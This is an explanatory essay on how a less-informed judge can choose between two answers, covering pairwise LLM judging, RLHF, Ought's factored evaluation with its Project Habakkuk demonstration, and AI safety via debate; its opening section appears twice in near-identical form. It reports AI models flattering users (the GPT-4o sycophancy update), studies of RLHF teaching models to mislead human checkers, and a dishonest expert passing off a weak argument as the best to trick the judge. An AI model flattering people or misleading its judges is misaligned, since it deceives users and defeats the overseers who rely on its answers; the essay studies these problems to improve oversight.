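# Choosing between two answers by asking for the best argument that one is better

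## Choosing between two answers that one cannot check

People often have to choose between two answers when they cannot check either one. Suppose a patient who wears glasses asks whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another says yes, because the money and time saved over ten years will make up for the cost of the surgery. Both answers sound sensible, and the patient lacks the medical knowledge to check them. Developers of AI systems face the same problem whenever a model gives two different answers to a question that is too hard for its human supervisors. One proposed solution is for the patient or supervisor to ask smaller questions about the two answers and use the replies to help choose between them.

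The surgery example comes from Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. Ought, a research organisation, studied the problem in experiments with people. It assumed that the experts don't care about the patient, only about the score the patient gives their answers. For a human expert the score could be money, and for an AI model it is a reward signal in training. The problem is then to assign scores so that these experts become as helpful as experts who do care about the patient. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, called this assumption a starting point and expected that a working scheme would have to assume more about the experts.

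In this setting, the patient is the judge, meaning the person or model that must choose between two answers. An expert is a person or model that knows more than the judge and supplies answers or arguments. The "yes" and the "no" are the candidate answers.

### Why the patient cannot check

The results of some tasks are easy to check. Anyone can count the territory at the end of a game of Go, and a bookseller knows whether the customer paid. In the surgery question, the patient could have the operation and see how it turns out, but would only find out years after the decision.

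Ikeda, Shimizu and colleagues (2017), in *Twelve-Year Follow-Up of Laser In Situ Keratomileusis for Moderate to High Myopia*, followed 37 short-sighted patients for twelve years after LASIK, the form of laser surgery in Ought's example. The patients' unaided eyesight averaged 0.82 of their corrected eyesight before surgery at three months, and 0.67 at twelve years. Their eyes had drifted back towards short-sightedness by about three quarters of a dioptre, but the drift did not become statistically significant until the four-year examination. A patient who paid the "yes" expert after a good first year would therefore have paid too early to take the drift into account.

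Even twelve years of results are hard to interpret. The study had no comparison group of people who kept their glasses, and Ikeda and colleagues warn that satisfied patients tended to stop coming back. Either expert could also quote the study. The "yes" expert would point out that the researchers saw no vision-threatening complications, and the "no" expert that 20 of the 68 eyes developed mild dry eye. How much dry eye should count against life without glasses depends on the patient's values, which a surgeon can't look up. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, advises patients in *What are the risks and how can I find the right doctor* to weigh risks and benefits by their "own personal value system".

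If the outcome comes too late, the patient can't easily judge the experts' reasoning instead, because the experts know more. Following a surgeon's full reasoning requires knowing how corneas heal and how much to trust a small study without a control group, and a patient who knew all that would have little need for the experts' advice. The patient instead gets a short version of the reasoning, and an expert who cares only about the score will choose the version most likely to persuade the patient.

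Lay people can still catch some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to medical advice from a chatbot, participants often recognised inaccurate advice, but they were more likely to miss errors when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low in risk. They saw one answer at a time, so the study doesn't show how they would have chosen between two.

### Why the judge compares

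A language model can take the place of the two experts. It chooses its words partly at random, so a developer can draw two different answers to the same question and ask a judge which is better. The judge's pick becomes the reward in training, which makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one picked and less likely to produce answers like the other.

Judges cannot be available throughout a model's training, so in practice developers collect their picks in advance. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper on the style of AI-written text, describes the usual procedure. A human rater or an AI model marks one of two responses as better, and developers use many such pairs either to train a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer, or to adjust the language model directly. When the procedure uses human raters and a reward model, it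 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The obvious alternative is to score each answer on its own, but that is harder for the judge. The patient has no idea whether the surgeon's "yes" should get 70 or 80 points out of 100, but may still have a view on which of the two answers is better.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested two ways of having OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In the first, GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the higher score won. In the second, it saw both answers together and replied A, B or tie. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% when GPT-5 saw both answers together. GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores, so two decent answers often got the same one.

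To see what the ties cost, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement over random choice each method captured:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

A coin flip has a recovery of 0% and a perfect judge 100%. Scoring reached 21.1% and comparing 61.2%.

Most of that difference comes from the ties. Where the judge expressed a preference, scoring agreed with the reference ratings 75.2% of the time, not far below the 81.1% for comparing. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied although the reference ratings differed, comparing nearly always produced a pick and was right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could tell many of these answers apart even though it gave them equal scores. Ties matter for training because they give the model nothing to learn from.

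I would not stretch the result too far.

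## Choosing between two answers that one cannot check

People often have to choose between two answers that they cannot check. Suppose a patient who wears glasses asks whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. Both answers sound sensible, and the patient, who is not a doctor, cannot tell which is right. Developers of AI systems face the same choice when a model gives two different answers to a question that is too hard for its human supervisors. One proposal is that the patient or supervisor ask smaller questions about the two answers and use the replies to help choose between them.

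The surgery example comes from a 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied the problem in experiments with people. Ought made the worst-case assumption that the experts care only about the score the patient gives their answers, and not about the patient. For a human expert the score could be money, and for an AI model it is a reward signal in training. The problem is then to assign scores so that these experts become as helpful as experts who do care about the patient. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, called this assumption a starting point and expected that a working scheme would have to assume more about the experts.

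The patient here is the judge, the person or model that must choose between two answers and knows less than those who argue for them. An expert is a person or model that knows more than the judge and supplies answers or arguments. The candidate answers are "yes" and "no".

### Why the patient cannot check

Some tasks have results that can be checked directly. Anyone can count the territory at the end of a game of Go, and a bookseller knows whether the customer paid. The surgery question can also be checked in a sense, since the patient could have the operation and see how it turns out, but the result comes years after the decision.

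Ikeda, Shimizu and colleagues (2017), in *Twelve-Year Follow-Up of Laser In Situ Keratomileusis for Moderate to High Myopia*, followed 37 short-sighted patients for twelve years after LASIK, the laser surgery in Ought's example. Three months after surgery, the patients' unaided eyesight averaged 0.82 of their corrected eyesight before surgery. After twelve years it averaged 0.67. Their eyes had drifted back towards short-sightedness by about three quarters of a dioptre. The drift did not reach statistical significance until the four-year examination, so a patient who paid the "yes" expert after a good first year would have paid too early.

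Even twelve years of results are hard to interpret, because the study had no comparison group of people who kept their glasses, and Ikeda and colleagues warn that satisfied patients tended to stop coming back. The "yes" expert could also quote the study's finding of no vision-threatening complications, while the "no" expert could quote its finding that 20 of the 68 eyes developed mild dry eye. How much dry eyes should count against life without glasses depends on the patient, so a surgeon can't look it up. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, advises patients in *What are the risks and how can I find the right doctor* to weigh risks and benefits by their "own personal value system".

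If the outcome comes too late, the patient can't easily judge the experts' answers by their reasoning either. Following a surgeon's full reasoning requires knowing how corneas heal and how much to trust a small study without a control group, and a patient who knew all that would have little need to ask. The patient instead gets a short version of the reasoning, and an expert who cares only about the score will pick the version most likely to persuade the patient.

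In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to medical advice from a chatbot, lay people often recognised inaccurate advice, but they could miss errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low in risk. They judged single answers, so the study doesn't show how they would have chosen between two.

### Why the judge compares

A language model can take the place of the two experts. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a developer can get two different answers to the same question, show both to a judge and ask which is better. The judge's choice serves as the reward, so training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one and less likely to give answers like the other.

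Judges cannot compare every pair of answers a model gives during training, so developers collect many of their choices and reuse them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper on the style of AI-written text, describes the usual procedure. A human rater or an AI model picks the better of two responses, and developers use the labeled pairs either to train a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer, or to adjust the language model directly. When the procedure uses human raters and a reward model, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

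Scoring each answer on its own is harder for the judge than choosing between them. The patient has no idea whether the "yes" is worth 70 points out of 100 or 80, but may still have a view on which of the two answers is better.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran both methods on the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. In one, GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the answer with the higher score won. In the other, it saw both answers together and replied A, B or tie. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% when GPT-5 saw both answers together. GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores, so two decent answers often got the same number.

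To see what the ties cost, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement over random choice each method captured:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

A coin flip has a recovery of 0% and a perfect judge 100%. Scoring reached 21.1% and comparing 61.2%.

Most of that difference comes from the ties. Where the scores did differ, they agreed with the reference ratings 75.2% of the time, not far below the 81.1% for comparing. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference ratings differed, GPT-5 nearly always picked one answer when comparing them, and was right 78.5% of the time. So it could tell many of these answers apart even though it gave them the same score. This matters for training because a tie gives the model nothing to learn from.

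The advantage did not hold in every setting. When Landesberg had judges choose among four answers by comparing every possible pair, comparing did worse than scoring, with 68.6% recovery against 79.8% for GPT-5 and 12.3% against 26.2% for a smaller model. These tests were small, on 40 and 100 questions. Landesberg also did not train a model on the picks. GPT-5 was stronger than the models that wrote the answers, so the 7,000 pairs are evidence about how to put the question to a judge, but hardly any evidence about a judge who knows less than the experts.

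*PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI judges notice when a response makes poor use of a user's history, reports a similar result. Over 403 pairs, scoring put the right response ahead 63.0% of the time and produced a tie 35.9% of the time, which leaves only about 1% of pairs where it put the wrong response ahead. Comparing picked the right response 89.0% of the time but failed to do so in the other 11%. Comparing gets more pairs right partly because the judge picks a response in cases where scoring would have produced a tie.

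Some of those choices are close to worthless. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges. Their average scores for competing answers were less than half a point apart on a ten-point scale, yet they picked winners when they had to compare, and often picked a different winner when asked again. The order of the answers also affects the choice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had judges assess whole AI systems over a couple of dozen questions. The judges agreed with one another far more when they compared than when they scored, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first than when they came second. Asking twice, with the order swapped, is an easy remedy.

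### When the better-looking answer wins

Swapping the order does not solve a deeper problem. The model learns which answer the judge preferred, and a judge who cannot check the answers will tend to prefer the one that looks better. Comparing answers may make this worse. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that AI judges favoured assertive, long-winded and flattering responses more when they compared than when they scored, although they were told to assess only whether the response did what the user asked. Training then amplifies whatever the judge favours. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, responses grow longer because raters prefer longer ones, and length accounts for much of the measured gain from this kind of training.

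OpenAI faced a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Users rated single answers, so this signal did not come from comparisons. But OpenAI also collected side-by-side preferences in tests before release, and the users in those tests seemed to like the new model. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI chose to release the update based on the users' response, and began to withdraw it within days.

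Experimental evidence that such training teaches models to mislead is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to choose between two answers to a question about a story and to argue for its choice. People given three minutes to check its choice and argument against the story accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after, while the model was right hardly more often.

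Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code. They found that the reward model was never given the story, and that the model in training was given so little of it that about 86 to 88% of the questions had no answer in the text. When they supplied the whole story, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one setup, which was not the one that produced the 41.0% and 65.1%, although the reward model in that one lacked the story too. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

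The original study is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it happens to represent the patient's situation rather well. A reward model that gets a question, two answers and an argument, but not the story, can reward only how the argument sounds. When the critics withheld the story in their own setup, accuracy did not fall, but it stayed close to chance. A judge that relies on how arguments sound may not teach a model to deceive, but it can teach the model very little about which answer is right.

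People may not firmly hold the preferences they report. The annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did not notice when the researchers swapped their preferences, and reward models absorbed the resulting errors without any visible change in the standard metrics.

### Questions the patient can settle

The patient needs help that does more than make one answer sound better. In consultancy, which researchers mostly use as a baseline, the judge hears one expert argue for one answer, with no opponent. The patient would hear the surgeon's case but not what it left out. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers, or for and against one answer, and each earns a reward if the judge sides with them. A debater is an expert with a side to defend or a reward for winning. The surgeon's opponent would have a reason to mention what the surgeon left out, though much depends on exactly what each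 debater is rewarded for.

Ought's scheme starts by distinguishing questions the patient can settle from those the patient cannot. Suppose the patient asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss in choosing between LASIK and glasses. One expert answers appearance, cost and risk of complications. Another answers fraud and cancer risk. The patient can read the ten posts and see which list fits them better, without medical training or a twelve-year wait, so an expert who invents a list loses the reward.

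The patient cannot directly check an answer to "Should I have the surgery?" or even to the milder question "What factors should I consider?" For all the patient knows, a list that starts with fraud and a list that starts with appearance might both be reasonable. But the patient can break the milder question into sub-questions, which are easier questions whose answers help settle a harder one. Two of these are "What do the ten posts discuss?" and "What does the most recent clinical trial mention?" The answers let the patient tell which list of factors is better. The next sub-questions are how surgery and glasses compare on those factors and what decision follows from the comparison. Answering them gives the patient grounds for choosing between the "yes" and the "no".

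Ought calls this factored evaluation. The judge assesses an answer by asking easier sub-questions, and assesses the answers to those in the same way, until it reaches answers it can judge directly. The patient still picks between two answers at every level, and that choice can still serve as the reward.

Reading the posts shows only whether a list reflects them accurately. Ten people who chose to write about their eyes may be no more typical than the patients who kept returning to Ikeda's clinic. Finding that out would take a further sub-question, which somebody has to think of asking. A patient who doesn't know what to ask can leave part of that work to the experts by asking them for the best argument that one answer is better than the other.

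## Project Habakkuk: asking for the best argument that one answer is better

Ought demonstrated this question in June 2019 on a case with a clear answer. Project Habakkuk was a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a frozen mixture of wood pulp and water. Its aircraft would attack German submarines in the part of the Atlantic that land-based planes could not reach. The British never built the full-size ship.

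In the demonstration, the experts have read a long Wikipedia article about the project that the judge cannot see. The judge must decide whether the project could have worked. Ought used this information gap as a stand-in for the gap between a patient and a surgeon. It planned to widen the gap by giving the experts whole books, then access to all of Google, and finally by recruiting people with deep knowledge of a field.

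The judge sees two answers. One is that the project could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The other is that it would not have worked because of fundamental problems with the approach. The second answer is right, since Stuhlmüller, who gave the demonstration, called the project "a terrible plan", but someone who has never heard of it has no way to tell. One expert is told to be as accurate and honest as possible. The other is rewarded for tricking the judge with an answer that sounds plausible but that any reader of the article would recognise as wrong.

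The full question begins "According to the Wikipedia article", which makes it easier than the surgery question. The right answer is whatever a careful reader of the article would conclude, so the judge doesn't need to know naval engineering and can settle a dispute with a quotation.

### From one judge to the next

The judge asks two sub-questions: "What is the best argument that the first answer is better than the second?" and "How strong is that argument?" The reply to the first is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that people can build a boat out of pykrete. The transcript of the talk and Ought's written notes number the two answers differently, but this is an argument for "could have worked", so that must be the answer the judge was asking about.

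The judge now has an argument but can't tell whether it is strong. So the second sub-question goes to a new judge, who sees only that question and the experts' two replies to it. One reply is that the argument is strong, and the other is that some claims refute it. The new judge can't choose between these directly either, and asks two further questions: would a claim that supposedly refutes the argument really refute it if true, and is the claim true?

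The claim is that the *MythBusters* team did not think pykrete would work at scale. The judge deciding whether this is true gets two replies, each with a different quote from the article. One quote is about pykrete being bulletproof. The other is about the team building a small boat but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. Only the second quote bears on the claim, so the choice is easy, and the judge can make it without knowing what Project Habakkuk was or why anyone is asking. Ought describes it as a choice made "with only local information".

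The results then go back to the earlier judges. The judge rating the argument learns that the claim is true and refutes the argument, and so picks the reply that some claims refute it. The original judge learns that the best argument for "could have worked" has failed, and so has a reason to pick "would not have worked".

None of these judges needs to understand the whole problem. The project page for Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each by their own clocks. The experiment then gives each copy 100 copies of its own. You could clearly answer more than you could alone, but Ought leaves open which tasks you still couldn't do.

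The chain is useful for AI training because it doesn't have to start from scratch for every question. Once a model reliably answers questions like the one about the quotes, judges can use its replies to choose between answers to slightly harder questions, and developers can then train the model on those choices. Stuhlmüller hoped to work up to questions like the one about surgery this way.

Choosing between the quotes is easy, but somebody also has to make the harder decision of whether the team's doubts refute the argument. Stuhlmüller simply supposes that they do. The doubts do undermine an argument that relied on the team's boat, and the boat was less impressive than it sounds. The team used wet newspaper instead of wood pulp and had to head back to shore after about half an hour because the boat was leaking. But a television crew's opinion hardly shows that naval engineers would have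 failed.

### The mirror question

A complete refutation of the *MythBusters* argument would remove one reason for thinking that the project could have worked, but it would not show that the project was unworkable. To look for a reason to think so, the judge can ask for the best argument for preferring "would not have worked". The judge can then ask for the best rebuttal, in case the argument sounds decisive only because nobody has answered it.

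In the illustrative tree below, each question gets two replies, and the indented questions help a judge choose between the replies above them. The *MythBusters* branch follows Ought's demonstration, with an extra reply or two, and the other branch applies the same method to the project's history.

- Could Project Habakkuk have worked? Replies: "could have worked" and "would not have worked". Choice: "would not have worked".
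  - What is the best argument for preferring "could have worked"? Replies: the *MythBusters* boat, and Churchill's enthusiasm for the plan. Choice: the boat.
  - How strong is that argument? Replies: strong, and refuted by the team's own doubts about a full-size ship. Choice: refuted.
    - If the team had those doubts, do they refute the argument? Replies: yes and no. Choice: yes.
    - Did the team have those doubts? Replies: a quote about bulletproof pykrete, and a quote about the doubts. Choice: the doubts.
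  - What is the best argument for preferring "would not have worked"? Replies: the ship would have sagged under its own weight unless a refrigeration plant kept it at −16 °C, and the ship would have used wood pulp that paper mills needed. Choice: the sagging.
  - What is the best rebuttal to that argument? Replies: engineers could have added steel and insulation, and pykrete is stronger than ice. Choice: steel and insulation.
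  - How strong is the argument after that rebuttal? Replies: still strong, because the refrigeration plant alone would have needed more steel than a whole steel carrier, and weak, because the engineers had a solution. Choice: still strong.
    - How much steel would the plant have needed? Replies: a quote with the US Navy's finding that it was more than for a steel carrier, and a quote about the 10,000 tons of steel that the Canadian builders had available. Choice: the Navy's finding.

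The branch for "would not have worked" also ends in a choice between quotes, but it gives the judge a better reason than the *MythBusters* branch does. The engineers planned to counter the sagging with steel and insulation, which helped raise the estimated cost from £700,000 to £2.5 million. A judge who never asked for a rebuttal would not learn that the sagging had a remedy, or that the remedy helped make the ship impractical.

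### Why the best argument, and why a comparative one

A judge who asks for *an* argument learns very little from the reply, because a wrong answer usually has some argument in its favor. If the judge asks for the best argument and it is weak, every other argument for that answer must be at least as weak. The judge can then rely on that one reply without going through all the others, which they have no time to do.

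Asking for a comparison keeps the expert's reply relevant to the judge's choice. Suppose the judge asked only for a good reason to believe that the project could have worked. An expert could truthfully reply that pykrete melts more slowly than ordinary ice, but people on both sides accept this, so it does not help the judge choose. It would help to know that Churchill and Lord Mountbatten, the head of Combined Operations, both backed the plan, because one of the two answers is that military commanders were to blame for its failure. A judge who has not read the article could not have known to ask about Mountbatten, but an expert asked for the best argument that one answer is better can look for whatever facts distinguish the two.

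The judge could instead break up the original task, and ask how strong pykrete is, how heavy the ship would have been and so on, until the replies were enough to give an answer. Ought ran experiments of this kind until March 2019. In an update that October, Ought gave several reasons for breaking up the evaluation of answers instead. If experts can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild those answers from small pieces, and checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up any interesting task also took extremely large trees of questions, though the trees for judging answers turned out to get large too.

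Stuhlmüller did not claim that the best-argument question was the best one to ask, and people working with Ought tried others. One was "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two answers is better?", with the judge then carrying out the procedure. This leaves even more of the work to the experts, including the choice of what to look at. Another approach was to ask the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of each answer are likely to mislead, and what evidence would most help the judge. A judge could also split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence on each, or ask for a complete argument for each answer at the start and then check both. Ought thought that each of these had some promise but that none was sufficient on its own.

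Asking for the best argument also has a drawback, because some good cases rest on several arguments, as the case against Habakkuk partly did. The ship needed scarce steel, nobody had worked out how to mount a rudder more than 30 metres high, and longer-range aircraft were making the ship unnecessary. If an expert can give only one of these arguments, the judge may underrate the answer.

### Passing off a feeble argument as the best

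Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted in the Alignment Newsletter that the two experts may give different replies to the sub-questions as well as to the first question. One sub-question asks for the best argument that one answer is better, and the dishonest expert can exploit it by giving a poor argument for the right answer.

Suppose the judge asks for the best argument for "would not have worked", and the dishonest expert replies that the ship would have used up wood pulp that paper mills needed. This objection is valid but weak. If the judge accepts it as the best argument and then asks how strong it is, the honest expert has to admit that it is weak. The judge then concludes that there is no good case for "would not have worked" and picks the wrong answer. The only false statement was that this was the best argument, and the honest expert can no longer correct it by the time the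 judge asks about strength.

The dishonest expert has to cheat differently when the judge asks for the best argument for "could have worked". A weak argument would now hurt the wrong answer, so the dishonest expert needs one that sounds strong, and may have to invent it. The expert might claim that the Navy tested a full-size hull and found that it lasted for years. The judge can ask for a quote to support this claim, and there isn't one. The objection about wood pulp would pass this check, because it contains nothing false.

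The judge is protected because the honest expert answers the same question. The judge sees the weak argument about paper next to the argument about sagging, and only has to decide which is stronger, without having to notice that something is missing. If that is not obvious, the judge can ask "How strong is that argument?" about each and keep the stronger one. This replaces the question of which argument is best with two questions about strength, where most of the original difficulty remains.

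In a reply to Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah ran into this problem while building trees from similar questions. The questions in his trees are what the best "defeater" of an answer is, meaning an explanation of what is wrong with it, then whether that defeater works, then what the best defeater of the defeater is. He thought that such a tree would work if the judge could "take on faith" that the defeater in each reply was the best one. Demski did not see why it had to be the best, since any defeater that works is enough.

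Both have a point, but about different steps. The judge can reject the *MythBusters* argument with one rebuttal that works, even if a better one exists. But to reject the answer "could have worked" because its best argument failed, the judge needs to know that there was no better argument. An honest expert who overlooked the strongest argument would mislead the judge as badly as a dishonest one who withheld it.

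### How strong is that argument?

Rating an argument's strength on its own is as awkward as scoring a single answer, but Ought's scheme again uses comparison. The judge has to choose between "It's a strong argument" and "There are some claims that refute it". The second reply is more useful than a bare verdict because the judge can ask what the claims are and whether they are true. In the demonstration, this step turns a vague question about strength into a specific question about what the *MythBusters* team thought.

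The question cannot always be made so specific. An argument's strength depends on the rest of the article, but the judge sees only what the experts bring up. For example, *MythBusters* did build a pykrete boat, which sounds like good evidence until one reads that the boat leaked. In experiments with film reviews, Ought (2020) found that a short quote could make a false claim look probable even though the rest of the review cancelled out the quote, and that judges often failed to notice when key evidence was missing.

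A rebuttal helps only if good rebuttals are easier to find than misleading ones. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a defeater that people can understand, because it is hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way nobody could explain. But a dishonest expert may also find a convincing reply to a good argument. If this were always possible, both experts could rebut each other forever, and the judge could not tell which was honest. Shah therefore wanted to assume that convincing dishonest replies sometimes run out. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that they are harder to find than honest ones.

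### What the recursion needs

Suppose that the judges at the bottom of the tree always choose correctly, and that every other judge chooses correctly as long as the replies to the sub-questions are correct. Then the judges just above the bottom get correct replies and choose correctly, so the judges above them get correct replies too, and so on up to the original question. This reasoning is valid for any tree that ends, but it is doubtful whether hard comparisons reduce to easy ones in this way and whether somebody can find the right questions.

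Shah distinguishes two versions of the assumption. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or come up with sub-questions whose answers settle it. The weak version requires only that a suitable tree exists and that people could check each of its steps, without ever accepting a wrong answer when the replies below it are right. The experts then have to be capable enough to find the tree. The best-argument question moves some way from the strong version towards the weak one, because the judge can ask it about almost anything while the expert supplies the content, but the judge still has to know what to do with the reply.

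*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes precisely when such a tree can be checked without going through all of it. The paper studies debates about a single claim, which could be "the first answer is better than the second". A debater called Alice defends the claim. She splits it into sub-claims and states which of them are true, and a rule agreed in advance determines from her statements whether the claim is true. Her opponent, Bob, picks one sub-claim for Alice to split again, and after a fixed number of rounds a human judges the remaining sub-claim. The rule must give the correct verdict whenever all her statements about the sub-claims are correct, so if Alice's claim is false, at least one of those statements must be false too. The same holds in every round, and Bob wins if he keeps picking sub-claims about which Alice's statement is false until one reaches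 the human judge.

Bob may not know which statements are false, so his chances depend on how many there must be. Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Alice states that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so she has lied about at least one sixth of all the papers, and all of these are among the two thirds that she called supportive. If Bob picks one of those at random, he finds a lie with a probability of at least

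$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If Alice instead states that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the verdict, and Bob's chance of picking it may be as low as 1 in 50. The same problem arises when a claim depends on all its sub-claims being true. If one of twenty sub-claims is false, Bob may have only a 1 in 20 chance of picking it.

To cover other rules, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would change the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total that makes this possible:

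$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every set } B \text{ that would change the verdict.}$$

If Bob picks each sub-claim with probability $t_i/\rho$, he finds a false statement with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the example with two thirds of the papers, $\rho$ is 4. Over $d$ rounds, he catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. Alice loses immediately if she offers a split more sensitive than the agreed limit.

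With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give Bob a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. By comparison, the full tree, with 99 sub-claims at each split, would have 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only put questions to the human judge and every split is at least this sensitive. For three rounds at a sensitivity of 4, such a method needs at least 58 human judgments to be right 95% of the time.

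The *MythBusters* branch is a small example of a sensitive argument. The refutation works only if the team had doubts and those doubts matter, so an error in either step ruins it. With only two steps the risk is manageable, because checking one at random finds an error at least half the time. Longer chains are riskier, and asking for the single best argument tends to produce chains. A case that rests on many separate considerations can survive an error in one of them.

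Li and colleagues also treat the human's judgment at the bottom as correct by definition, but real judges make mistakes. If four judges in a row each have a 90% chance of choosing correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are right is only about 66%. By October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for questions that a quote from a text could settle.

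## A holiday question: what each arguer is rewarded for

An expert's reply to a best-argument question depends on what the expert is rewarded for. The expert might be rewarded when the judge picks that argument over a rival reply to the same question, or the reward might depend on which of the two original answers the judge finally chooses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest with the second kind of reward and introduced it with the question "Where should I go on vacation?"

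### The holiday as a debate

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, can be copies of one AI model. Alice names Alaska as a destination, and Bob names Bali. They then take turns making short statements. At the end, the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins while the other loses.

Bali sounds warmer, so Bob starts ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater gives up because they have nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing that it could be expedited.

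The debaters leave out most of what matters for a holiday, such as Bali's nicer beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. They follow a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should have won, even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Alice would in effect have admitted that Alaska isn't the best.

The rule is meant for training a model, not for planning a holiday. If Alice loses whenever she opens with the second-best place, she has a reason to open with Hawaii next time. Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on debate, made a similar point in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. She said that winning one debate is only some evidence that an answer is good, but she described the hope that a model trained to win many debates ends up giving correct answers. Users could then read the trained model's opening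 answer and skip the debate.

The debaters don't have to take opposite sides. Both may say Bali, and Alice may also argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward such an admission of ignorance, but only if Alice can defend it, because otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody can know.

A small experiment with images of handwritten digits tested the value of committing to an answer. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. Two debaters who saw the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the dishonest debater had to name the wrong digit at the start, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. When any wrong guess counted as a win for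 the dishonest debater, accuracy was 74.4%. Commitment helped a lot, but the debaters could not lie about pixels the way people arguing about a holiday can lie about passports.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, found the holiday example unrealistic. In an online discussion with the same title as the paper, *AI Safety via Debate*, he asked why Alice would bring up the passport if she knew that Bob had a good reply. Irving agreed that the example was "overly simple". But if Alice is losing, she may have nothing better to try. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind starts a risky fight because only winning counts. A losing debater may gamble on a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or on a misleading one.

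### The same holiday as factored evaluation

Factored evaluation can start from the same two answers. The judge asks for the best argument that Alaska is better than Bali. One reply is that the passport won't arrive in time, and another is that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. It is February, so the judge picks the passport argument. A second judge rates its strength by choosing between "strong, because you can't go without a passport" and "weak, because an expedited one takes two weeks". A third judge checks the two-week claim. The results go back to the first judge, who then asks for the best argument for Bali.

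The judges hear much the same statements as in the debate, but the experts earn their rewards differently. Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, explained the difference in the same online discussion. He had proposed amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by passing sub-questions to an AI model. Ought calls the version that uses reinforcement learning "factored evaluation". In that version, the model earns rewards for its replies to a sub-question as if somebody had asked that sub-question on its own, whereas in a debate each reply supports one of the original answers.

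Let $s$ be an expert's reply to a sub-question $q$, and $s'$ the rival reply. Let $A$ be the original answer that a debater defends, and $B$ the other one. The expert then tries to make one of these probabilities as high as possible:

$$\text{factored evaluation:}\quad \Pr(\text{judge prefers } s \text{ to } s' \text{ as a reply to } q)$$

$$\text{debate:}\quad \Pr(\text{judge chooses } A \text{ over } B \text{ after the whole debate})$$

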